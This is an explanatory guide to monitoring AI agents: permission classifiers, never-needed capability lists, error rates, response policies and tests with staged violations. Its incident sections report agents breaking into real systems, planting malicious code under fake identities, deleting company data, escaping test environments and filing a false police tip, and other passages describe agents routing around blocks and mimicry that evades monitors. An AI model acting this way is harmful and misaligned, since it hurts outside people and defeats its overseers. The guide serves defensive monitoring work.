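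In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't asked the agent to force-push, which overwrites the history of the code. A never-needed rule doesn't require a judgement about consent, because no request within the role would justify the action. Anthropic has since added something similar to auto mode, where the classifier should never approve actions in certain categories, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. Companies can add their own categories. To take such an action, users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

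### Error rates change with the work

A monitor's error rates can vary widely between sets of tasks. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 requests that deliberately left the target or the risk unclear. They judged each of the 253 actions that changed something, and found that auto mode missed 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authorisation.

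Part of the reason was that 36.8% of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't assess. An agent that couldn't find the command it expected often got the same effect by editing a file. Even among the 160 actions the classifier assessed, it missed 70.3% of the violations and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the legitimate actions.

Ji and colleagues chose requests where the right answer was hard to determine, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's. But they show why it is risky to use a published rate in the precision formula for a different agent. An agent that gets vague requests from many users will probably have more false alarms and misses than one with a narrow job.

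A false block also becomes more likely as a run gets longer. If a classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 8% in a run of 20 legitimate calls and 55% in a run of 200. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, saw a denial in about 10% of its sessions. False alarms alone could produce a similar figure if a typical session had about 25 calls that needed checking, although Anthropic presents the figure as evidence that the classifier is useful.

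### Showing the monitor what a command does

Some false alarms happen because the monitor has too little information. Suppose an agent proposes to run "make clean", a command whose effect depends on a file in the project. It could delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. A classifier that reads only the command has to treat both cases the same way.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Caper. It takes a snapshot of the agent's workspace, runs the agent's command without internet access and records the system calls. It then gives a model a short report of what changed, which sensitive files the command read and where it tried to connect. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

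To measure false alarms, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each had a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin was always a false alarm.

| What the approving model saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
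| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented harm at least as well as observing them, but only observing them reduced the false alarms. A version of auto mode that used another company's model as its classifier blocked 3.9% of the safe twins, but 62.7% of the dangerous tasks it handled ended in harm. Caper added about half a second to each command it allowed and 1.5 seconds to each one it blocked.

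The snapshot can't undo anything that happens outside the workspace, so Caper first disconnects it from the internet. A tool could also detect that it is being tested and wait to act, and the researchers didn't test attackers who adapt to the system. The report would still be useful for a monitor that only raises flags, since a reviewer can decide much faster from a list of changed files than from the text of a script.

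### Searching old records for rare events

Anthropic's search for unauthorised internet access shows how rare a serious violation can be. After Anthropic found a fourth incident in which one of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, it searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

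The initial scan escalated about 2% of the transcripts, or 2.3 million for every incident. A model could read that many, though no team of people could. The false alarms interrupted nobody because the runs were already over. A filter for a search like this can therefore be much less precise than one that pages an engineer.

It is more important that the filter doesn't miss anything, because the later review can't recover a transcript it never receives. Anthropic's earlier search covered only about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. To save time, Anthropic chose them with an AI-driven search, which overlooked the group containing the fourth incident. Claude Code's auto mode has the same limitation, because the reasoned check doesn't run on actions that the fast filter lets through.

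### Asking people to approve actions

People who see many prompts stop reading them, so sending every uncertain action to a person is less safe than it looks. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Most prompts concern safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for a whole piece of work, which suggests they look closely when a question is less frequent and more important.

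Anthropic then tested people's attention directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They knew they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

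Testers rarely caught commands that the classifier missed. They blocked only six of the commands it had allowed, and both missed the other 110. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved. Testers also got worse with time, stopping about 17% of the commands early in a session but only 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic develops Claude Code and ran this test itself, shortly before making auto mode the default. The testers also had less reason to be careful than usual, because they worked in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often either side would have refused a safe one. Still, the gap is so large that people probably miss most dangerous commands when these are mixed in with many routine ones.

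Anthropic's data on real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which a person approved each action, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users choose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

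Too many prompts can also lead people to turn the checks off. In June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule to let some shell commands run without asking, and for most of them the rule was broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off altogether.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits at OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users let the coding agent Codex run any command that starts with "python". The paper's system keeps most of the agent's work inside a sandbox and has a model review only requests to leave it. In an illustration of typical use at OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay in the sandbox. The reviewing model approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds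 a safer way to continue after four of those denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. Users therefore get three questions instead of 720 and are more likely to read them.

The reviewing model caught 90.3% of overeager actions in a synthetic test. But OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims.

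### The possible responses

A monitor can respond to a flag in several ways, and more than one may be appropriate at once.

| Response | Effect | Cost if the agent was behaving properly |
|---|---|---|
| Log the action | Leaves evidence for later | Almost none |
| Alert a person and let the run continue | Someone can look while the agent works | A few minutes of that person's time |
| Refuse the action and give a reason | Stops one action; the agent can try another way | A retry, or sometimes a failed task |
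| Undo the action | Restores files from a snapshot | A retry |
| Pause the run | Stops everything until a person decides | Delay, which may last all night |
| Revoke a credential | Stops everyone who is using it, including a thief | Work stops for every agent that shares it |
| End the run | Discards the agent's context | The work so far, unless the team can resume it |

Revoking an agent's token and ending its run solve different problems. If an attacker has copied the token to another computer, ending the run doesn't stop the attacker. If a planted instruction has taken over the agent, revoking one token leaves the instruction in the agent's context, and the agent may try something else. Parkinson and colleagues point out that information also stays in an agent's context after the agent loses permission to read it. An agent that has read private code can still leak it after losing access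 to the repository, for example by posting it in a comment. After a serious flag, the team should therefore usually revoke the token and end the run.

Permissions that expire are a milder form of revocation. In the budget system that Parkinson and colleagues propose, extra access lapses when a short lease ends, and repeated requests make further access use more of the budget. Nobody has yet tested how well this works in practice.

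### When to intervene

The right response depends on how likely the violation is, how much harm it would do and how much an interruption costs. Let p be the probability that the flagged action is a violation, H the harm if it is, and C the cost of interrupting legitimate work. Letting the action go ahead costs p × H on average, and interrupting it costs (1 − p) × C. The monitor should therefore intervene when:

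p × H > (1 − p) × C

For the general classifier in the earlier example, p is about 0.2%, so intervening is worthwhile if the harm would be more than about 480 times as bad as the interruption. For the never-needed rule, p is 75%, so the harm only has to be more than a third as bad as the interruption.

Suppose refusing one call costs five cents in wasted computing, and getting an engineer to look at a flag costs $20. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two monitors need different responses:

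| Response | Worth it for the classifier's flag if the harm exceeds | Worth it for the never-needed flag if the harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the call | $24 | 2 cents |
| Alert an engineer | About $9,600 | About $7 |

A classifier can be useful even if more than 99% of its flags are false. It can refuse calls automatically, because wrongly refusing one does little harm, but it shouldn't alert an engineer every time. When a rule flags an agent for using a capability its role should never need, the flag is usually worth an engineer's attention.

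The formula assumes that intervening prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only part, H should include only that part. For example, once a script has sent a token to an attacker, ending the run may prevent very little of the remaining harm, while revoking the token may prevent most of it.

The team won't have time to estimate H during an incident, so it should give each entry on the never-needed list a rough severity in advance. Anthropic used a scale from 0 to 10 when it compared the two modes. An action that a user can fully reverse on their own machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

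Sometimes the best choice is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* treats this as a decision problem. Acting on every alarm is expensive because most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless, so the paper analyses policies based on waiting times. With an agent, more evidence may arrive within seconds. Each flag multiplies the odds of a violation by:

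(1 − m) / f

A flag from the general classifier multiplies the odds of a violation by about 208. If ten in a million calls are violations, one flag raises the probability of a violation from 0.001% to 0.2%. If the same agent's next call is also flagged, and the classifier's errors are independent, the probability rises to about 30%. A third flag raises it to 99%.

In reality, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A classifier that misinterprets a user's request will probably make the same mistake when the agent tries again, so three flags on the same action may be little better evidence than one. Flags from different sources are more informative. If the classifier flags a command and the host's record shows that the command opened a password file, it is much less likely that both are mistakes. But waiting is reasonable only while the agent can do little damage, as with a silent alarm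 from a decoy.

### Refusing an action and letting the agent continue

Claude Code normally refuses a dangerous action without stopping the run. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call, along with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of a way around the block. Most false alarms therefore lead only to a retry. OpenAI's system works similarly, and Trębacz and colleagues report that in internal use Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of the refusals it receives.

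An agent that keeps attempting refused actions needs a limit. According to Anthropic, Claude Code stops and asks the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session. In an automated job with no user present, it ends the process. It also refuses an action if it requests a verdict from Anthropic's server and doesn't get one, so a fault can't silently disable the monitor.

These limits should rarely stop a well-behaved agent in a session of ordinary length. If the classifier wrongly refuses 0.4% of the calls it checks and its errors are independent, three false refusals in a row are extremely unlikely, and 20 would take about 5,000 checked calls on average. But an agent that runs for weeks without a new session could make that many calls and reach the total limit through false alarms alone. A limit on refusals per day or per thousand calls would suit such an agent better.

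Giving a reason for each refusal helps an honest agent correct its plan, but it also shows a hijacked agent which part of its plan to change. OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer, and Caper's message includes an instruction not to repeat the same operation in a different form. That instruction may work on an overeager agent, but it is weak protection against one that is following an attacker. The monitor should therefore check whether the agent achieves the refused effect in another way, as when agents that couldn't run a command edited a file instead.

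### Responses for the issue summariser

The summariser's team can choose most of its responses in advance:

| What the assistant does | Response |
|---|---|
| Reads a pull request that an issue mentions | Log it |
| Tries to post a comment | Refuse and give a reason; pause the run if it tries again |
| Requests another private repository | Refuse, pause the run and alert a person |
| Runs a script that reads the token file and contacts an unknown server | Block the connection, revoke the token, end the run and alert a person |

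An attempt to comment is on the never-needed list, but the likely harm is small and the agent may only be trying to help. A request for private code could be the start of a leak, and the summary can wait until somebody has read the issue that came before the request. The team loses little by ending the run and starting again without the suspicious issue, because a summary takes only a minute to produce.

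Ending the run could be dangerous for other agents. An agent stopped halfway through moving a database, for example, might leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. The team should decide beforehand when such an agent can safely stop. The monitor can then block any further out-of-role actions immediately and pause the run at the next safe point.

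## Testing the flags against real and staged violations

Since error rates vary so much with the work, a team has to test its monitor on its own agent, preferably before any flag can interrupt real work. The test has four parts:

1. Replay records of legitimate runs and count the false alarms.
2. Stage known violations and count the misses.
3. Replay records of past incidents.
4. Time how long each flag takes to arrive.

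Tests should report misses and delays separately for each capability on the never-needed list, because a good average can hide a flag that never works.

### Replaying clean runs

In a replay, the monitor processes the record of an old run as if the run were happening now. If the run was legitimate, every flag is a false alarm. The team should replay runs that weren't used to write the list. If the author started from 3,000 runs and dropped every entry those runs used, replaying the same 3,000 will produce no false alarms, whatever the true rate is.

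The record also has to contain whatever the monitor normally checks. A log of tool calls is enough to test a rule about tool names, but not a rule about which files a script opens. If nobody kept a log of the system calls, the team has to rerun the tasks with the host monitor on.

Test speed also matters if any rule counts actions over time. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026) describes a test that sent about 250 requests a second to a monitor with a limit of 60 a minute. The monitor correctly reported an abnormal rate, but the test counted those reports as false positives.

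Sorting false alarms by cause can show that most come from one source. *Parallax* (2026) tested its system, which checks agents' actions before they run, on 50 ordinary development actions, such as installing a package or sending an email. The system blocked none of them in its default configuration and 18 in its strictest one. A classifier trained to recognise the text of prompt injections caused 14 of those 18 blocks by mistaking normal actions for attacks. The default configuration uses a different check for the kinds of action this classifier often misjudges.

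Somebody should read each flag from a "clean" run before counting it as false, since the run may contain an overeager action that nobody noticed. Anthropic found that its automated monitors had correctly flagged some flawed training environments, but human reviewers had dismissed the flags as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

### Staging violations

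Clean runs can't show whether the flags miss violations, and waiting for the agent to misbehave may not either. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) ran Claude Code, with the model Claude Opus 5.5, through 288 episodes that included staged attacks. The agent completed every task and never proposed an unauthorised action, even without the protection under test, so the researchers got no evidence about whether the protection works.

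The team therefore has to supply the violations itself. The simplest way is to have a script perform them from the agent's own account, which tests the monitor without involving the model. Sharma and colleagues tested their permission system in a similar way. They assumed an agent might depart from its task for any reason, and wrote calls that each departed from it in one specific way. When a check misses one of these calls, the tester knows which kind of departure the check can't detect.

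For the assistant that summarises GitHub issues, a first set of staged violations could look like this:

| Never-needed capability | Staged violation | Record that should trigger the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Writing to a repository | Post a comment in an empty test repository | Tool calls |
| Reading another private repository | Read one that contains only dummy files | Tool calls, then GitHub's access log |
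| Running a shell command | Print the date | System calls |
| Opening a file of passwords or tokens | Open a file that holds a fake token | System calls |
| Connecting to an unlisted server | Connect to a test server that the team owns | Network traffic |

None of these actions does harm if the monitor misses it. The team should also switch off each recorder in turn to check that somebody gets an alert when the records stop.

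The team needs situations that tempt a real agent, because a script can't show what happens when one oversteps, tries again after a refusal or mixes the violation into an hour of ordinary work. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) builds such situations from real cases. The researchers first fix the task and the boundary that the agent shouldn't cross. They then write a scenario that specifies the materials, the paths the agent could take and the point where it comes under pressure, and turn it into a task that runs in a sandbox. Once a task works, they create more by changing one dimension at a time, without changing the structure of the boundary.

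The summariser might be barred from reading other private repositories. In one version of the test, an issue mentions such a repository in passing. In another, the issue can't be understood without it, and in a third, the tool for reading comments has also stopped working. If the agent reads the repository only in the third version, the team learns something about when the agent oversteps, as well as whether the monitor catches it.

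The prompt for such a test shouldn't list what the agent may do unless real users' prompts do too. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent given a list only has to check its actions against it, while the test is meant to show whether the agent can infer the limits. Their paired prompts were byte-for-byte identical except for the paragraph about permissions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from that paragraph.

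Something other than the monitor must determine whether a violation took place, or the monitor's output would be checked against itself. *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* used a separate classifier to judge whether a model had cooperated with each request, and the researchers froze the classifier before they widened the rules of the gate they were testing. For a never-needed capability, the check can be much simpler because it only has to establish whether the agent opened the dummy file.

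The people who receive the flags need testing as well. In a test of human approvers that Willison describes, Anthropic swapped one dangerous command into each session of routine prompts. A team can test its own engineers the same way by staging an occasional violation without warning them.

### How little a small test proves

Anthropic's auto mode classifier missed nine of the 52 overeager actions in a curated test set, a miss rate of 17%. It might well have missed five or 14 in a different set of 52 actions of the same kind.

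The Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For k misses in n trials, with p = k/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With k = 9 and n = 52, p is 0.173 and the interval runs from 9.4% to 29.7%. The classifier might miss as few as one overeager action in eleven or as many as nearly one in three. Anthropic would have needed around 220 actions to narrow the range to about five percentage points on either side.

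When a test finds no errors, the lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or about 3.84/(n + 3.84). This is slightly more cautious than the rule of three.

| Result | Observed rate | Compatible true rates |
|---|---|---|
| No false alarms in 50 actions (*Parallax*, default) | 0% | 0–7% |
| 18 false alarms in 50 actions (*Parallax*, strictest) | 36% | 24–50% |
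| 9 misses in 52 violations (Anthropic) | 17% | 9–30% |
| No false alarms in 10,000 samples | 0% | 0–0.04% |

The first result looks perfect, but an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day could still trigger up to 70 false alarms a day. The last figure is the bound that *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* gives for a test of that size, and even that would allow nearly 400 false alarms in a million calls, far too many for a flag that pages an engineer about ten real violations.

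Splitting a test by capability makes each sample smaller. If a team stages ten violations for each of five capabilities and catches all 50, the miss rate for any one capability could still be as high as 28%.

These formulas assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials of a fixed rule are not. A rule against opening a certain file will catch the same attempt every time or never, so repeating it 50 times shows no more than trying it once. The team learns more from ten attempts that differ in the tool, the target and the time of day. Repetition is more useful for testing a model-based classifier, which can classify similar actions differently, although its errors also tend to cluster.

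### One classifier, two miss rates

In April 2026, Ji and colleagues independently tested auto mode and found a miss rate of 81.0% (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). That interval is well above Anthropic's 9–30%, so chance can't explain the gap between the two tests, which measured different things.

Anthropic's 52 actions came from real sessions in which a coding agent had gone too far. Ji and colleagues wrote their 128 requests to make clear what the user wanted but deliberately leave ambiguous how far the agent could go. The requests cover four maintenance tasks: cleaning up code branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. Each task has 32 versions, which vary in how precisely the request names its target (four levels), how much the action could affect (four levels) and how risky the environment is (two levels).

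Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the test, reports the counts behind the rate. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authorisation and missed the other 115. It also wrongly blocked 22 of 111 legitimate actions. Claude Opus judged whether each action was authorised, and people checked its verdicts. The test placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so the only difference between a violation and a correct action could be which branch or job the agent picked.

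The 81.0% also includes actions that auto mode allows without a check, but the rate was still 70.3% for the actions the classifier assessed, so most of the gap probably comes from the ambiguous requests.

Auto mode's miss rate depends on how precise users' requests are, so neither figure applies in general. A team should expect a rate closer to the stress test's if its users write vague requests like "clean up the old branches", and closer to Anthropic's figure if their requests are precise.

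Violations made up 56% of the actions in the stress test, compared with perhaps a few in a million in ordinary work, so precision looks far better in the test than it would in practice. In the test, 27 of the 49 blocked actions (55%) were real violations. With ten violations in a million actions and the same error rates, about one in 100,000 blocked actions would be a real violation.

A list of capabilities the role should never need would also have missed most of these violations. For example, an agent that tidies branches has to be able to delete them, and whoever writes the list can't know in advance which branch a particular user will want to keep.

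### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got an unplanned test of its flags in July 2026 while comparing two cyber ranges. These are simulated networks where an agent must solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

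In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and wrote to the project's maintainers, one of whom refused the change. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

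The agent had been using the anonymising network Tor. On the morning of July 28, the fourth day of this activity, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems through Tor. Staff began reading the agent's record within minutes and soon found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, they stopped every run and isolated the machines. They found the rest of the 19 actions over the following hours and days, using automated scans and manual review.

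| What the agents did | Who or what caught it |
|---|---|
| Sent data through Tor | AISI's general security monitoring |
| Proposed malicious code to a public project | A maintainer and another GitHub user, then AISI's staff after the Tor alert |
| Sent emails and files to real people | AISI's review after the alert |
| Exposed attack tools on the test machine to the internet | AISI's review after the alert |
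| Left messages and account details for other agents | AISI's review after the alert |

Tor is a nearly ideal entry for a never-needed list, because an agent that has to download tools for an exercise has no obvious use for it. One alert was enough to uncover everything else. But the flag caught a side effect rather than the actions most likely to hurt somebody, which were the code change and the messages. People outside AISI noticed the code change before AISI's monitoring led anyone to it. The timeline of that attack in AISI's technical report, reproduced by Willison (2026), spans 34.5 hours.

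AISI blames this partly on its monitoring, which wasn't built to watch the evaluation as it ran. A monitor built for that could have checked each action against the reason for the internet access, which was to download tools. Downloading a tool requires reading from outside sites, but it doesn't require opening accounts, emailing strangers or proposing changes to other people's code, so each of those actions could have had its own flag. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with six internet services, which alone would have given such a monitor several chances to flag it.

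AISI has begun to build real-time monitoring and finer network controls. It has also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of old evaluations, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it had missed. Any team that writes a new rule can likewise run it over old records to estimate how often it raises false alarms, and may also find an incident nobody knew about.

General network monitoring has reportedly caught other agents. While Alibaba was training its agent model ROME, a firewall reportedly flagged traffic unrelated to the agent's task. According to Cybersecurity News Digester, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, where Hugging Face's own security team detected and stopped them.

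### Replaying Anthropic's incidents

In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises that were online by mistake. The incidents spanned seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic later replayed the three main incidents through several monitors to see which would have intervened.

| Model | What it did | Share of its actions auto mode would have denied |
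|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed | 66% |
| Opus 4.7 | Mistook a real company for the exercise's fictional target, copied its user data and deleted records | 55% |
| An internal research model | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it recognised that they were real | 7% |
| An early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not replayed |

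Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents but mostly failed in the third. The percentages matter because Claude Code asks its user what to do after three refusals in a row. If an agent's actions are independently denied with probability p, the average number of actions before three consecutive denials is:

(1 − p³) / (p³ × (1 − p))

This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the research model. These figures are rough because real denials aren't independent, but they show that a monitor can miss a third or more of an agent's actions and still stop a long attack early. The limit of 20 refusals per session might eventually have stopped the research model too, since its run had more than 1,200 actions.

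A replay can't show what an agent would have done after first being blocked, because nothing blocked it in the original run. Anthropic therefore restarted Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 from the points where auto mode would have blocked them. Opus 4.7 generally dropped its attack on the real target, but Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic did only a few of these restarts, so they are weaker evidence than the replay.

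The classifiers that Anthropic uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked all three incidents, but they would also have stopped the legitimate exercise. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (a few thousand words), probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, including many from before the model reached the internet. Anthropic doesn't use them in such evaluations because they would block legitimate work. A team that tests a monitor by replaying incidents should therefore also replay clean runs of the same role.

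Anthropic's new live monitors for escape attempts and unexpected internet access are a better fit, because an agent in an offline exercise has no reason to do either. When run on a replay of these incidents, the monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic built them after the incidents, so the replay confirms that they close a known gap but can't show how they would handle a new one. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident.

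Three incidents are also a very small test, since a monitor that catches all three could still have a true miss rate of up to 56%. To get more material, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and the newer Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Tasks that are impossible within scope are therefore a good way to stage violations, though these rates are probably higher than in normal use because an automated auditor was trying to provoke the models. In every harmful run, the model also treated some part of the situation as fake in its reasoning, so its actions may differ from those of an agent on a live system.

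Impossible tasks are best avoided outside this kind of test. AISI found that some of its prompts had led agents to wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the rules. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm before any run that the challenge can be solved.

### The false police tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page had a form for witnesses, and the model filled it in as a witness who might have seen somebody nearby.

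The model's instructions worked like a deny-list. They prohibited logins, new accounts, purchases, giving out personal data and any destructive submission, but Anthropic concedes in its own report that they "did not rule out form submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) adds that the notification went to the police department's spam folder. Nobody at Anthropic or the police knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its test logs on September 28, 72 days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches this kind of behaviour.

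A test that staged one violation for each prohibition in those instructions could have passed and still missed this problem. Testers should therefore draw staged violations from an inventory of everything the agent's tools can do, including actions missing from the never-needed list. If a tester submits a harmless form on a test page and no flag appears, either a rule isn't working or nobody has decided whether the role needs forms.

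That decision isn't obvious here. An agent that performs tasks on random web pages has good reasons to use some forms, such as search boxes, so a flag on every form would raise many false alarms. The team could narrow the role to reading and searching, or send the agent to copies of web pages where a submitted form reaches nobody.

### Timing each flag

The team should measure a flag's speed as the time from the violation to the alert, and record people's response time separately. AISI responded in less than an hour, but the alert came on the fourth day, so a faster response would have made almost no difference. The early Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August, when it was gathering transcripts for an outside review.

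Staged violations make delays easy to measure because the tester knows when each violation happened. For every capability, the tester records when the action ran, when the flag appeared, when a person opened it and when the agent stopped. A check on tool calls can raise its flag before the call runs. A flag based on a cloud service's access log may arrive minutes after the action, and one that depends on a nightly search of transcripts can take a day.

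Averaging the times hides these differences. Suppose nine of ten staged violations raise a flag almost immediately and the tenth takes six hours because its log reaches the monitor only once a night. The average is about 36 minutes, which isn't close to any of the actual times. The median and the slowest time are more informative. A violation that never raises a flag should count as a miss and be left out of the timing figures.

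How quickly a flag must arrive depends on how quickly the capability can do damage. A script can send the summariser's token to another server in under a second, so a flag that arrives ten minutes later is useful mainly for deciding which token to revoke. A flag for an unwanted comment on an issue can take an hour. If a flag is too slow for the harm it is meant to limit, the team can move the check to a faster layer or block the action. The false police tip went out at about 11:30 on a Saturday night, so the team should also stage some violations at night and at weekends, when a flag may arrive on time but nobody is there to read it.

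## Harm done with permitted capabilities

A monitor that flags only capabilities outside an agent's permitted list can pass every test and still miss harm done with permitted capabilities. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) uses the broader term "authority failure" for any agent that exceeds its task with access it already has. Its example is the AI Security Institute's agents, which misused GitHub through internet access that the institute had deliberately given them. A list based on their role could have flagged much of that misuse, but no list can flag harm an agent does with capabilities its job requires.

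### The overlap between permitted and harmful

Flags can catch harm only when the agent does something outside its list of permitted capabilities. In mimicry, the agent does harm using only permitted capabilities, and its actions look like ordinary work. This doesn't have to be deliberate. If the issue summariser leaves out a serious bug, the record looks the same whether the model made a mistake or followed a planted instruction.

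The overlap puts a floor under the miss rate. If a share q of all violations lies inside A, and the monitor misses a share r of the rest, then:

miss rate = q + (1 − q) × r

In the earlier example of a million tool calls, seven of the ten violations used capabilities that weren't on the never-needed list, so q was 70%. Better logs can reduce r, but even perfect logs would leave the miss rate at 70%.

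A has to contain sequences of calls because calls that are harmless separately can do harm together. A list of individually permitted calls allows every sequence of them, and P permitted calls can form P^n sequences of length n. Two calls can form 1,024 different sequences of length ten, while 40 calls can form about 10 quadrillion, which is too many for anyone to have reviewed even if someone has reviewed each of the 40 calls.

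In *Efficient Context Sensitive Intrusion Detection*, Giffin, Jha and Miller (2004) formally asked whether the set of system-call sequences that a monitor accepts contains an attack. This question is harder to answer for an agent because harmful sequences are harder to specify. For example, an email to a customer can be helpful or fraudulent depending on its wording.

Intrusion-detection research showed in the early 2000s that attackers can stay within a monitor's model of normal behaviour. A team should therefore assume that an agent's permitted capabilities will always allow some harmful actions, and try to reduce the number of such actions.

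### Counting the dangerous calls left open

In 2001, Wagner and Dean proposed a way to measure how much room a monitor leaves an attacker. At each step of a program's run, the tester counts the dangerous system calls that the monitor would accept next, then takes the average over all n steps:

average branching factor = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n

Giffin, Jha and Miller used this measure to compare monitors of procmail, a program that filters mail. A monitor that ignored which part of the program was making each call left an average of 14.2 dangerous calls available at each step. A monitor that kept track of this left 0.79, and procmail could still make every call it needed.

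A tester can apply the measure to agents by counting tool calls instead. Suppose a coding assistant has 16 write tools and access to 50 repositories, and the tester counts every combination of write tool and repository as dangerous. Suppose also that a typical task has ten steps, and only the last two require writing.

| What the monitor lets through | Dangerous calls open per step |
|---|---|
| Any writing tool, in any repository | 800 |
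| Any writing tool, in one repository | 16 |
| The same, but only in the last two steps | 3.2 |
| One writing tool, in one repository, in the last two steps | 0.2 |

Restricting the repository makes by far the largest difference, and it is also the easiest change to make.

The average should be read alongside the highest count at any single step. If the same task took 22 steps and still wrote in only two of them, the average would fall from 3.2 to 1.5, although an attacker would have just as many chances to write. The measure also treats adding a label and overwriting a branch as equally dangerous. It counts only calls, so the issue summariser, whose two permitted calls can only read, scores zero even though its summaries can mislead people.

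### Limits on arguments, recipients and amounts

A team can reduce the overlap between permitted and harmful actions by allowing a tool only with certain arguments. Giffin, Jha and Miller did this for system calls by analyzing a program's code to find which arguments it could legitimately use. For example, they narrowed a rule that let a program read anything so that it could read only the file it had just opened, 16 or 128 bytes at a time.

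For an agent that pays suppliers, the equivalent is a register of permitted accounts and a maximum payment. But a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. An agent that can pay up to $500 at a time and makes 40 payments a day could send $20,000 a day to the wrong supplier without being flagged. A daily limit of $2,000 would cut that possible loss by 90%.

*NOMOS* (2026) compares a check on every tool call, based on written policies, with a filter that chooses the agent's tools once, at the start of a task. On one set of AgentDojo tasks, 11.8% of attacks succeeded with the filter, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 58.3% because the filter removed tools that some tasks needed. With the per-call check, no attacks succeeded, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 8.3 percentage points.

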